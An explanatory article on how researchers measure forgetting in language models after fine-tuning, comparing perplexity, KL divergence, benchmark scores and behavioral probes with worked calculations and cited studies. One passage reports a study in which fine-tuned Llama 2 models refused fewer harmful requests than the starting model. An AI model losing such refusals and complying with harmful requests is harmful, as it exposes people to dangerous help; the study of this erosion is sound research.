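# Perplexity, Benchmarks and Behavior as Measures of Forgetting in Language Models

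## Three ways to measure what a model has forgotten

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers train it in stages, and each later stage changes the same numerical weights that store what the model learned earlier. A model may therefore lose some of what it learned from human writing when developers turn it into an assistant or a programming tool, which researchers call forgetting. How much forgetting they find depends on whether they measure how well the model still predicts ordinary text, how many exam questions it still answers correctly, or what it tends to do in a given situation.

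### Pretraining, post-training and forgetting

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a training program runs the model over a very large body of mostly human-written text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Predicting well requires more than grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a document that begins a worked solution to 347 × 28. A model needs the procedure for long multiplication to continue it. To continue a web forum discussion, it needs some representation of the participants, including their goals and personalities.

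Pretraining produces the base model, which continues documents and answers a question only where an answer is a likely continuation. According to RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, pretraining optimizes next-token prediction rather than assistant behavior.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example conversations until it reproduces the assistant's side of them. Preference optimization uses pairs of replies in which a judge preferred one, and makes the model more likely to write replies like the preferred one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and an automatic check or a learned scorer rewards the good ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 2.15 million conversations and some multiple-choice questions, which come to about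 4 billion tokens over two passes, and then 270,000 preference pairs.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, showed that a network can forget what it has learned almost at once when it trains on something new, an effect that researchers now call catastrophic forgetting. In their experiment, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a small network learned the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, then trained on the 17 that include a two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 percent to 20 percent within five rounds of the new ones, to 1 percent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

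Networks forget because the things they learn share weights. Each thing a network has learned depends on many weights, and a training step changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current examples, without protecting the answers to earlier ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost entirely unable to learn continually as people do.

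The damage need not be total, though. French reports that McRae and Hetherington saw catastrophic interference disappear when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, because new examples then resembled the old ones. A language model that has had long pretraining is probably closer to that case than to the addition network. French also describes an early dispute about how to measure forgetting. A network that failed to reproduce its old answers could often relearn them very quickly, so the failure does not by itself prove that the answers were erased from the weights.

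### Loss, perplexity and KL divergence

The most direct test of whether a model has kept its pretraining is to repeat the pretraining task. Researchers take held-out text, meaning text of the original kind that the model did not train on, and record the probability that the model gives to each token as it comes. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

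Here N is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 to the tokens of a three-token text, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, which average 2.30 nats per token.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(L), which in this example is 10. This means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice among 10 equally likely tokens. Perplexities are comparable only when they are computed on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Comparing one model before and after further training normally meets both conditions.

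Loss compares a model with the text. KL divergence compares two models with each other. After a given context c, let p be the base model's probabilities for the next token v and q the trained model's:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v | c) log [ p(v | c) / q(v | c) ]

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models assign every token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the trained model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51 nats. Swapping p and q gives 0.37 nats, so a paper should state which direction it uses.

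Researchers then average this figure over many contexts, and the average is hard to interpret without knowing where the contexts came from. An average over held-out pretraining text measures how much the model has changed on the old material. If the contexts are prompts and answers from the new task, the average measures how much the model has changed on that task, and a large value may be what the developers wanted.

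KL divergence and loss are closely related. If the base model had written the held-out text, the rise in loss after training would equal KL(p ‖ q). On text written by people, the two can differ, because training may bring the model closer to what people wrote. The loss then falls, even though the KL divergence is above zero.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known right answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. To measure forgetting, researchers run the benchmark before and after the training and compare the scores. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference relative to the starting score, so a fall from 70 percent to 60 is a loss of about 14 percent. It classes a loss of less than 1 percent as none and one of more than 20 percent as catastrophic. The starting models had already gone through instruction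 tuning, as is usual when a firm adapts somebody else's model, so the figures measure drift from an assistant rather than from a base model.

A benchmark can miss forgetting because its score covers only the questions it contains. When Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad English exam of academic knowledge, rose by 0.4 percent, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4 percent.

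### Behavioral probes

A behavioral probe tests what a model tends to do or choose, not only whether its answers are correct. The researcher writes a set of situations, collects the model's replies (often many per situation), sorts or scores them, and compares the results before and after training. Many probes target default behavior, which is what a model does when the prompt does not ask for a particular manner or character.

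*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), for example, tested a model that had acquired compassion toward animals in mid-training, an extra round of training before the usual post-training. The study fine-tuned one copy on general helpfulness data and another on programming data, then scored all three versions on 30 English items. The starting model scored 60.2 percent. The helpfulness copy scored 35.7 percent, doing worse than the starting model on 24 items and better on one. The programming copy scored 65.2 percent, a gain that chance could easily produce. So the loss depended on the content of the new training, not just on the model being trained further. However, 30 items on a single theme are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and the model had acquired the trait only recently. A tendency present throughout a pretraining corpus might be more or less durable.

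Probing a base model poses its own difficulty because the question has to take the form of a document. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 method that puts fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the question. The replies then depend on the sample conversations as well as the model, so using different samples might change the "before" measurement.

### One model, three readings

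In a hypothetical example, a company trains a base model into a customer-service assistant. The model's perplexity on a held-out sample of novels, news and forum posts rises from 10 to 12, an increase in loss of 0.18 nats per token. Its score on a 1,000-question exam stays at 70 percent. The company also gives the model a moral dilemma 100 times before the training and 100 times after. In the dilemma, a shop worker finds out that a friend on the staff takes unsold food home against the rules, and wonders what to do. Before the training, the model advises talking to the friend in 60 replies, staying silent in 25 and telling the manager in 15. Afterward, it advises telling the manager in 85 replies and talking to the friend in 15.

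Measured by perplexity, the model has forgotten in the sense that it now gives less probability to the words people wrote. It may have lost facts and turns of phrase, or it may have kept them all and shifted probability toward orderly, help-desk-style prose. Perplexity averages over all the words, so it can't distinguish these cases on its own.

The exam shows no forgetting of what its thousand questions cover, and even that is uncertain, because the model may have lost 40 right answers and gained 40 others.

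The dilemma has no single correct answer, so forgetting here can't mean answering incorrectly. The model's default advice has changed, though if asked it could probably still make a good case for having a quiet word with the friend. Whether that change counts as forgetting depends on the definition. Thede and colleagues include any systematic drift that harms capabilities, default behavior or reliable execution, but they add that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the application. This may be one, since the shop's owner may well prefer the new advice.

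### The argument from pretraining

Some writers hold that AI systems keep humanlike dispositions through post-training. To predict human text well, a model has to represent human motives and norms. Marks and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic argue that it thereby learns a large repertoire of characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Dario Amodei likewise writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models inherit humanlike motivations from pretraining and that post-training is thought mostly to select among them. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* calls humanlike behavior the apparent default, which developers do not have to instill. The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* goes furthest and describes alignment itself as inherited from the corpus. The relative size of the training stages supports this view. Instruction tuning has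 traditionally cost a small fraction of what pretraining costs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that each pretraining token can convey up to about 16 bits of information, whereas a pass-or-fail reward for an entire answer conveys at most one. Experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* also support it. Models whose pretraining text included favorable discussion of AI stayed better aligned than the comparison models after identical post-training.

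One reason for doubt is that post-training now uses data on a scale comparable to early pretraining, as Thede and colleagues note. Marks and colleagues themselves expect that a massive expansion of post-training would make models less like their base, though in 2025 they saw no sign that their account had become less predictive. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* disputes the hypothesis that a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining, and objects that its proponents were thinking of the academic post-training of the time, which focused on style. Another reason for doubt is that values seem to arise in post-training. *Where do LLM values come from* calls base models powerful but incoherent and credits post-training with the assistant's coherent traits. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through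 their training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally established a model's values and preference optimization rarely changed them afterwards. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) conclude that post-training makes large language models less human-like. The Cosmos Institute also discusses a deeper objection, that a system can model human norms without being subject to them, just as an actor can play a saint and a villain equally well without being a saint.

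### Fluency, facts, skills and dispositions

Both positions are claims about what survives training, so testing them requires a way to measure what survives. Low perplexity may show only that a model can still write and predict ordinary prose, and a steady exam score may show only that it can still pass exams. At least four things can survive or disappear, and a model may lose some and keep others.

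Fluency is command of the grammar and idiom that make up much of any text. Facts are particular pieces of information, such as who founded a company. *Exploring Forgetting in Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Liao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) separates facts about named entities from competence at tasks because their loss is easier to identify. When a model fails at an abstract task, it is hard to tell whether it forgot how to do the task or never could. Skills are procedures that work on new cases, like the long multiplication in the worked solution.

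A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations, such as returning favors, refusing certain requests or deferring to authority. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly traces faults in disposition and errors of fact to different stages of training. If a model gets history wrong, the cause is likely in the pretraining data. If it gives correct information in a condescending way or refuses a reasonable request, the fault lies in post-training. The condescending model still has its fluency, facts and skills, so even a perfect exam score would not reveal the condescension.

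A probe needs to test many different dilemmas to show a shift "across many situations". The hundred replies about the unsold food all concern one shop and one friend. To claim that the imagined model now defers to authority, the company would have to find the same shift in dilemmas about hospitals, schools and families, with different wordings of each. It would also have to compare the results with the base model's whole spread of 60, 25 and 15, since the base model had no single answer.

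## Why the measures can disagree: a calculation

After its training, the customer-service model predicted human prose less well, scored the same on its exam and gave different advice. These results can differ without any measurement error because each measure weights the model's next-token probabilities differently. Loss averages over every token in a sample of text. An exam score usually depends only on which answer ranks first. A behavioral probe depends on a few decisive points in the reply to a particular kind of prompt. Dilution, sharpening, gaps in coverage and offsetting can each make the measures disagree, and a calculation with small numbers can show how.

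### Dilution

Suppose a fraction f of the tokens in held-out text reveal the writer's disposition, such as the words after "I think you should" in a reply to someone with a problem. If further training raises the model's loss by d nats on each of these tokens and doesn't change it on the others, the mean loss rises by f × d.

Let f be 0.0001, or one token in 10,000, and let d be 3. A change of three nats is large: the model's probability for what people wrote falls by a factor of 20, for instance from 60 percent to 3 percent. Yet the mean loss rises by only 0.0003 nats, and perplexity goes from 10 to about 10.003. For perplexity to rise by even 1 percent, one token in 300 would have to reveal the disposition.

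The same arithmetic is a reason not to infer much from a large rise in perplexity. In the customer-service example, perplexity rose from 10 to 12, an increase of 0.18 nats, and tokens of this kind would account for less than 0.2 percent of that increase.

In real text, a small set of common words contributes much of the average loss. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured loss separately for each entry in a model's vocabulary and found that 5 percent of the entries accounted for about half of the total. Common words are easier to predict on average, but they occur so often that their total loss is larger. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025) reports that perplexity varies more across single tokens than across averages over chunks or documents.

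Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, studied why perplexity failed to predict how well models use long documents. They computed each token's probability twice, once given the whole document before it and once given only a short stretch of preceding text, such as 64 tokens. In a collection of reports, fewer than 10 percent of the tokens became much easier to predict with the whole document. On a retrieval test, perplexity on the answer tokens tracked accuracy closely, but perplexity on the other tokens hardly did. Perplexity averaged over only selected tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a long-document benchmark, while ordinary perplexity had almost none.

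That selection suits long documents but may not suit anything else. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares strategies for step-by-step reasoning in short contexts. In that comparison, ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82, while two versions of the selective measure had 0.60 and 0.62.

Knowing which tokens to select is harder for a disposition. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) gave four base models prompts built around two sentences that differ in a few decisive words, such as "herself" and "himself" after "Katherine can't help". One prompt labels the two sentences correctly and the other swaps the labels. A model counts as accurate if the correct prompt has the lower perplexity. Accuracy did not correlate with the share of the perplexity difference that came from the decisive words. In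 the tests on pronouns and stereotypes, that share was at most about half. Prins and colleagues caution that a stereotype may depend on the meaning of a whole sentence, so the difference need not come from any single word. Advice to have a quiet word with a friend is probably more like the stereotype than the pronoun, since it can take up a paragraph.

Dilution can also hide an outright mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model of a common type confidently copies some bit string at every length, then for long enough strings there is another that it copies wrongly with almost no increase in perplexity. The second string differs from the first in one bit. Changing one bit of a long input barely affects the output, so the model, given the second string, outputs the first and gets one bit wrong. Averaging divides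 the loss from that error by the length of the string. An error that adds 7 nats of loss raises the mean over 10,000 tokens by 0.0007 nats.

### Sharpening

The opposite disagreement, in which loss rises a good deal and accuracy stays put, needs only one choice between two continuations. Suppose that people continue a text in one way 70 percent of the time and in another way 30 percent of the time. A model that matches them has a loss of

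−0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3 = 0.611 nats,

and no model can do better. Now suppose that training sharpens the split to 97/3. The loss becomes

−0.7 log 0.97 − 0.3 log 0.03 = 1.073 nats.

The more common continuation is still the model's top choice, so its accuracy stays at 70 percent. If the model samples its answers, they match the text in 69 percent of cases, up from 58 percent. In a behavioral probe that samples 100 replies, the less common choice would appear about 3 times instead of 30, but a probe that records only the top choice would show no change.

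Veličković and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how much more accurate a model must become to make up for greater confidence. At 97 percent confidence, accuracy would have to rise from 70 to 83 percent to keep the loss at 0.611. A model whose accuracy rose only to 80 percent would have a loss of 0.726, and anyone who judged it by perplexity would conclude that it had got worse.

They also trained a small model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On strings of up to 16 bits, the lengths it had trained on, loss and test score had a correlation of −0.94, so copies with lower loss almost always scored higher. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. Perplexity may be similarly misleading for an assistant tested on ordinary web text after long post-training,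 although the assistant has seen such text before.

Sharpening does not necessarily destroy information. Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less random by raising every probability to a power and rescaling the results to sum to one. The original 70/30 model would produce a 97/3 split at a temperature of about 0.24, with no change to its weights. Sampling the sharpened model at a temperature of about 4.1 restores the 70/30 split. One temperature can undo the change across a whole text only if training sharpened every choice equally.

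Exam scores can also change when loss barely changes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the probability the model gives the right one falls from 51 to 49 percent. The loss on that answer rises by only 0.04 nats, but the model's top choice is now wrong.

### What a small KL divergence permits

In the sharpening example, the loss rises by 0.462 nats, which is exactly the KL divergence from the original model to the sharpened one. The two figures agree because the original model matched the data. In general, let r be the frequencies in human text, p the base model's probabilities and q the trained model's:

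rise in loss = Σ r log(p / q) = KL(r ‖ q) − KL(r ‖ p)

When p and r differ, the change in loss can be far from KL(p ‖ q). Suppose that people split 70/30 between two options (r), the base model splits 80/20 (p), and training moves the model to 58.5/41.5 (q). The base model overestimates the more common option and the trained model underestimates it, but both have a loss of 0.639 nats, so perplexity is unchanged. The trained model nevertheless picks the less common option about twice as often, and KL(p ‖ q) is 0.104 nats.

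Nobody knows r for real text. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers therefore can't generally estimate a model's divergence from the data, and use loss as an upper bound on it. The divergence between two models is easier to estimate, because a researcher with access to both can compute the probabilities each assigns.

A small divergence limits how much the choice of a single token can change. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event, for instance that the next token is "yes" or "sure". Pinsker's inequality bounds it:

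TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q) / 2)

The bound also holds for averages because the square root is a concave function. If the mean KL divergence is 0.02 nats per token, the mean total variation distance is at most √0.01 = 0.1. The probability of any next-token event therefore shifts by at most 10 percentage points on average across the sampled contexts. Like the loss, this average can stay small even if the model's predictions reverse completely in one context out of 10,000.

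Divergence also accumulates over a reply, which runs to hundreds of tokens. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole replies is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over replies that the base model writes. If the average is 0.02 nats per token, the total for a 500-token reply is 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 2.2 on the total variation distance, which is uninformative because that distance never exceeds 1. Divergences averaged over human-written text can't be summed in this way, because the base model did not generate the contexts.

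A model's usual advice can reverse with a divergence much smaller than 10 nats. If the share of replies that recommend talking to the friend falls from 60 percent to 3, the divergence can be as low as 1.44 nats, or about 0.003 per token. A developer who wanted to use Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that no behavior in such replies shifts by more than 10 percentage points would have to keep the mean divergence at or below 0.00004 nats per token. These are worst cases, though, and the whole 10 nats could come from changes in contractions and paragraph breaks, with the advice unchanged.

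KL divergence is also only the mean of a log ratio, so two models with the same KL divergence can differ in the ratio's extreme values. Chen and colleagues therefore measure the share of answers that are at least N times as probable in the data as under the model. In a graph-reasoning task, this share sometimes grew during training even as the model's KL divergence from the data kept falling. For large N, the share predicted better than KL divergence whether at least one of N sampled answers would be correct.

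### Coverage

With dilution, the sample still contains some of the relevant tokens. If a kind of context never occurs in the sample, f is zero, and even a large change in that context does not affect the mean.

Much of an assistant's work takes place in such contexts. Special markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and tools return logs or structured data. A held-out sample of novels, news and forum posts contains practically none of this. The customer-service model could therefore continue a forum thread about the unsold food just as it did before, but recommend telling the manager when a user asks the same question in a chat. Its loss on the old text would not change. A change in one format probably affects the other somewhat, because the model uses the same weights for both, but only a test can show how much.

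Format alone can greatly change a model's loss. Magnusson and colleagues compared models on 546 kinds of text and found that one model had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one collection and 14 on an overlapping set of papers from another. The first collection contained large amounts of typesetting code. The model had trained only on filtered web pages and had probably seen little such code, so the high perplexity reflected a gap in its training rather than forgetting. Even so, a model that does well on one version of a text may do badly on another version of much the same material.

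KL divergence partly avoids the problem because researchers can compute it on chat prompts without a human-written continuation. But a base model may have been pretrained on few or no chat markers, so its probabilities after one are a doubtful standard for what the trained model should have kept.

### Offsetting

In a mean loss, improvements on some text can also cancel out declines on other text. If half of the held-out text is news and half is forum posts, and training lowers the loss on news by 0.2 nats and raises it on forum posts by 0.2 nats, the mean doesn't change. Changes can't cancel this way in KL divergence, because it is never negative in any context.

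Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, measured a case of this by comparing models with vocabularies ranging from about 24,000 to 196,000 entries. With the largest vocabulary, loss on the 20,000 rarest words was higher than with the smallest (13.40 nats, up from 11.18), while loss on the 2,500 most frequent words was lower by roughly 0.1. Overall loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136. Chung and Kim trained a separate model for each vocabulary, so no model forgot anything, but the averaging works the same way when one model trains further. Liao and colleagues suspect that common, easy tokens kept perplexity from reflecting a decline in entity recall in their experiments.

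Overall perplexity can also rise even when a model gets better at predicting many tokens. *MiLe Loss* (2023) describes a training objective that gives extra weight to tokens that are hard to predict. At its stronger settings, the model predicted medium and difficult tokens substantially better than with ordinary training, but overall perplexity was higher because easy tokens, which make up most of the text, became very slightly harder to predict.

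The same effect can occur in behavioral probes. If a model starts to defer more to employers and less to parents, a single deference score may not change.

### Which mechanism produces which disagreement

| Mechanism | Typical disagreement | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Loss barely rises, but a probe finds a large change | Measure loss only where the disposition should show |
| Sharpening | Loss rises and sampled replies vary less, but exam scores hold or improve | Compare top choices, then recompute the loss at a higher temperature |
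| Coverage | Loss on the old text holds, but behavior changes in chats or tool use | Present the same situation in both formats |
| Offsetting | The mean loss or score holds, but results get worse on some texts or situations | Report each kind of text or situation separately |

Sharpening could explain the first two readings of the customer-service model. If two tokens in five were choices like the 70/30 one, sharpening them all to 97/3 would raise the mean loss by about 0.18 nats without changing any of the top choices. Sharpening does not easily explain the third reading, because the model's most common advice switched from talking to the friend to telling the manager. The company could test whether this switch is confined to the chat format by presenting the dilemma as a forum post and counting how often the model's continuations give each piece of advice.

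## Loss on the original text: forgetting laws and missed facts

Mean loss is convenient for studying forgetting, although it can hide a great deal. Computing it takes only the model and a sample of text, and it changes smoothly enough that researchers can fit a formula to small experiments and predict the loss in larger ones. But studies that measured more than the loss have found that the measures only sometimes change together.

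### A law for the rise in loss

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, pretrained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. They then fine-tuned copies on twelve kinds of text, among them scientific papers, emails, computer code and parliamentary debates, in 1,500 runs altogether. Their measure of forgetting was the rise in loss on held-out text from the pretraining corpus. They fitted the following law separately for each kind of fine-tuning text:

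L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

L₀ and L are the pretraining loss before and after fine-tuning. D is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning set, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining text in the fine-tuning mixture. A, B, E, α and β are positive constants that depend on the kind of text.

Loss rises more with a larger fine-tuning set because the model can train for longer before it starts to overfit, and so drifts further from its starting point. It rises less in a larger model. In the formula, mixing in pretraining text has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times as large. E is about 0.05 or 0.06 nats for every kind of text, so the law always predicts at least a small rise. Bethune and colleagues attribute this minimum rise to the size of the training steps. Pretraining ends with very small steps, and going back to larger ones undoes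 some of the benefit of the small steps, even if the new text is pretraining text.

For scientific papers, A is 1,523, B is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06. If the smallest model trains on 30 million tokens of papers and no pretraining text, the predicted rise is

1,523 × 30,000,000^0.30 / 41,000,000^0.74 + 0.06 ≈ 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68 nats,

which nearly doubles the perplexity. If 1 percent of the mixture is pretraining text, 1 + Bp is 6.44. The 0.62 shrinks to 0.16, and the total rise is 0.22 nats, or a perplexity about 24 percent higher. The largest model would lose only 0.11 nats even without the pretraining text. (The published exponents are rounded, so these results are approximate.) One percent is very little text. In one run that Bethune and colleagues describe, the model had seen only about 600,000 pretraining tokens by the time its loss on the new material was lowest.

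The law's mean error is 0.49 percent. When fitted only to models of up to 334 million parameters and sets of up to 3 million tokens, it predicted the results for larger models and sets with an error of 0.83 percent. Both percentages are of the total loss, not of the rise. On a loss of 3 nats, 0.49 percent is 0.015 nats, which is small compared with a rise of 0.68 nats but is a fifth of the 0.07 nats that the law predicts for the largest model with 1 percent of pretraining text. Relative to the rise, the law is therefore most accurate where forgetting is severe.

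### Agreement with the starting model

An earlier law, from *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024), measures forgetting differently. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B chat, an assistant that Meta released in 2023. One set of runs used OpenOrca, which pairs instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the other used 100 news articles from September 2023, too recent for the model to have seen. Most runs used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a smaller set of added ones.

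Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as the fine-tuned model's loss on Wikipedia text, with the starting model's predictions as the targets instead of the actual words in the articles. This loss is closely related to KL divergence. It is above zero even before fine-tuning, because the starting model doesn't give its own predictions a probability of 1.

The paper gives three reasons for ignoring the real words. If the starting model predicted a text badly, it had little knowledge of that text to forget. Improvements on some passages may offset declines on others. And if the starting model gave the real word a low probability, fine-tuning may barely change that probability even when it changes which word the model ranks highest. The first two reasons apply equally to benchmark scores, which also compare the model's answers with fixed correct ones.

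On the harder questions of ARC, a multiple-choice science test, the starting model scored 54.1 percent and a model fine-tuned on OpenOrca scored 52.0 percent, yet the two gave the same answer to only 67.2 percent of the questions. Kalajdzievski concludes that the fine-tuned model succeeds or fails on a different 32.8 percent of the test. This is too strong, because some of the changes may be from one wrong answer to another. If there were no such changes, about 17 percent of the questions went from right to wrong and 15 percent from wrong to right. If nearly all the changes were between wrong answers, only about 2 percent of the questions went from right to wrong. Neither the score nor the agreement rate can distinguish these cases. The agreement rate also falls when the fine-tuned model corrects a mistake, so it measures change in general rather than forgetting.

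Forgetting in this sense rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell. Each 0.1-nat reduction in that loss came with about 0.17 nats more forgetting on OpenOrca and about 0.11 on the news articles. The straight lines explained 94.5 and 97.4 percent of the variation, respectively. Kalajdzievski infers that, with conventional methods, stopping early or training fewer weights can't prevent forgetting without also reducing performance on the new task. For other ways of fine-tuning, such as training only the top three layers, the line explained just 19 percent of the variation, while a formula based on the number of trained weights and the number of steps explained 87 percent.

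Kalajdzievski also tested behavior by giving each model 50 harmful requests and reading the replies. The starting model refused 32, the model trained on news refused 24 and the model trained on OpenOrca refused 16. Neither fine-tuned model refused any request that the starting model had accepted, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few requests. In the examples printed in the paper, the prompt already contained the opening words of a compliant reply, so the test may measure resistance to that kind of pressure more than ordinary refusal.

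On the exam, the order was reversed. Training on news lowered ARC scores substantially, while training on OpenOrca lowered them much less. According to Kalajdzievski, OpenOrca's worked reasoning helps with the exam, but the dataset also teaches the model to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Which model had forgotten more therefore depended on whether forgetting was measured by science questions or refusals. Llama 2's refusals came largely from its post-training, so the example concerns a disposition that developers added, not one the model picked up from human writing.

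### What a forgetting law can and cannot assert

A developer can use a law of this kind to predict roughly how much the average loss on the old text will rise after fine-tuning a model of a given size on a given amount and kind of text. Bethune and colleagues use the pretraining loss as a proxy for general knowledge, but they measured only losses, so their experiments don't test the proxy. They also took every measurement at the point where loss on held-out fine-tuning text was lowest. The law doesn't cover reinforcement learning or training past that point.

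The law also omits at least one cause of forgetting. Bethune and colleagues pretrained all their models on roughly 100 tokens per parameter. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied that ratio in *Forgetting in Language Models* and found that models forget more when pretraining has nearly filled their capacity. They pretrained small models on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on text it had generated. A model with 20 pretraining tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one of the same design with 17,000 could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Some developers now train small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so a law fitted at 100 may underestimate how much those models forget.

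Marek and colleagues are more optimistic than Kalajdzievski about preventing forgetting. For models with spare capacity, the penalty nearly eliminated it, and text that the model had generated worked as well as real pretraining text. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an assistant that they trained to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average, and the penalty almost entirely prevented the decline, so in this case keeping the model's next-token probabilities stable also preserved its test performance. Without the penalty, training the model to predict another developer's pretraining corpus caused more forgetting than fine-tuning on Verilog alone, probably because that corpus was also new to the model.

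A law that predicts the average rise in loss also can't show which texts the model has forgotten, such as whether they are encyclopedia articles or forum posts. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned the open model OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and recorded the rise in loss on each of about 140,000 pretraining documents. Loss rose more on some documents than on others whatever the model learned. A formula that gave each document one fixed susceptibility and each task one fixed strength explained more than half of the variation. The rest depended on the pairing of task and document. Posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, for instance, were forgotten less when the model learned to summarize and more when it learned certain paraphrasing tasks. Similarity between the task and the document barely predicted the forgetting,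 with correlations below 0.1.

### Falling perplexity and missing names

Liao and colleagues argue that perplexity can miss forgetting entirely. They first trained GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 490 million tokens, then tested it on samples of that text in the order it had seen them. Perplexity was about the same on the earliest text as on the latest. The result doesn't show whether the model had forgotten nothing or perplexity had failed to detect the forgetting. The model had trained on only a third of a token per parameter and had an average perplexity of about 300, so it had learned little that it could forget.

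Their main experiment used a smaller GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters, and two corpora. The model trained first on corpus A, either 8 billion tokens of OpenWebText or 13 billion of the Pile, and then on corpus B, 49 billion tokens of SlimPajama. All three are general collections of English text. Perplexity on A kept falling while the model trained on B, and the switch was barely visible in the perplexity curve.

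To look for lost facts, Liao and colleagues chose names of people, places, works and organizations from Wikipedia that were among the more frequent half in A (here the Pile) and the less frequent half in B. They used two measures of recall, in both of which the model reads 32 tokens and then writes 32 more, always taking the most probable one:

- M_in starts from a passage that ends with the name. It is the share of the model's 32 tokens that match the original text, position by position. In an illustration with shorter passages, the original continues "The Amazon Rainforest," with "known as the Earth's lungs". A model that writes "known as the Moon's lungs" matches four words out of five and scores 0.8.
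- M_ex starts from the passage just before the name. The model scores 1 if the name appears anywhere in what it writes and 0 if not, and M_ex is the average over all passages. After "The Mona Lisa, painted by", the continuation must contain "Leonardo da Vinci".

Both scores dropped sharply when the model moved from A to B and recovered slowly. Perplexity on the same passages also got worse at the switch, but then partly recovered. The partial recovery fits Liao and colleagues' suspicion that easy tokens mask forgetting.

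The experiment shows that average perplexity on a corpus can improve while a model stops producing particular names from it. It is weaker evidence about how much the model forgot overall, partly because the model was still learning English. If general progress lowers the loss on A by 0.10 nats and forgetting raises it by 0.04, the measured loss falls by 0.06. B was about four times the size of the Pile sample and came from similar sources, so training on B was partly further training for A. The model also still had much to learn. On three benchmarks that Liao and colleagues ran on models of this size, the standard version scored 27 percent on HellaSwag and 23 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and 53 percent on the Winograd test, where guessing gives 50. A large model at the end of its pretraining improves much more slowly, so general progress would be less likely to hide forgetting.

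The choice of test passages is also a problem, because Liao and colleagues kept only those for which the model produced the name after training on A. M_ex therefore started at 100 percent and could only fall. It left out names that the model got wrong after A and right after B, although on the ARC exam such gains may have been nearly as common as the losses. The filter also favors names that the model got right by luck. In a later experiment without the filter, a standard model produced the name in only about 0.5 percent of passages, so the successes were probably fragile, and almost any further training, including more training on A, might have lost some of them.

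A fair test would need a second model that kept training on A for just as long, with the same filter. Liao and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained a model intensively on chosen passages, then resumed training on ordinary text from the same source as before, and recall of those passages again fell sharply. This rules out a difference in style between A and B as the only cause. It also weakens the original explanation, because it shows that recall can drop even when the names are not rare in the new text.

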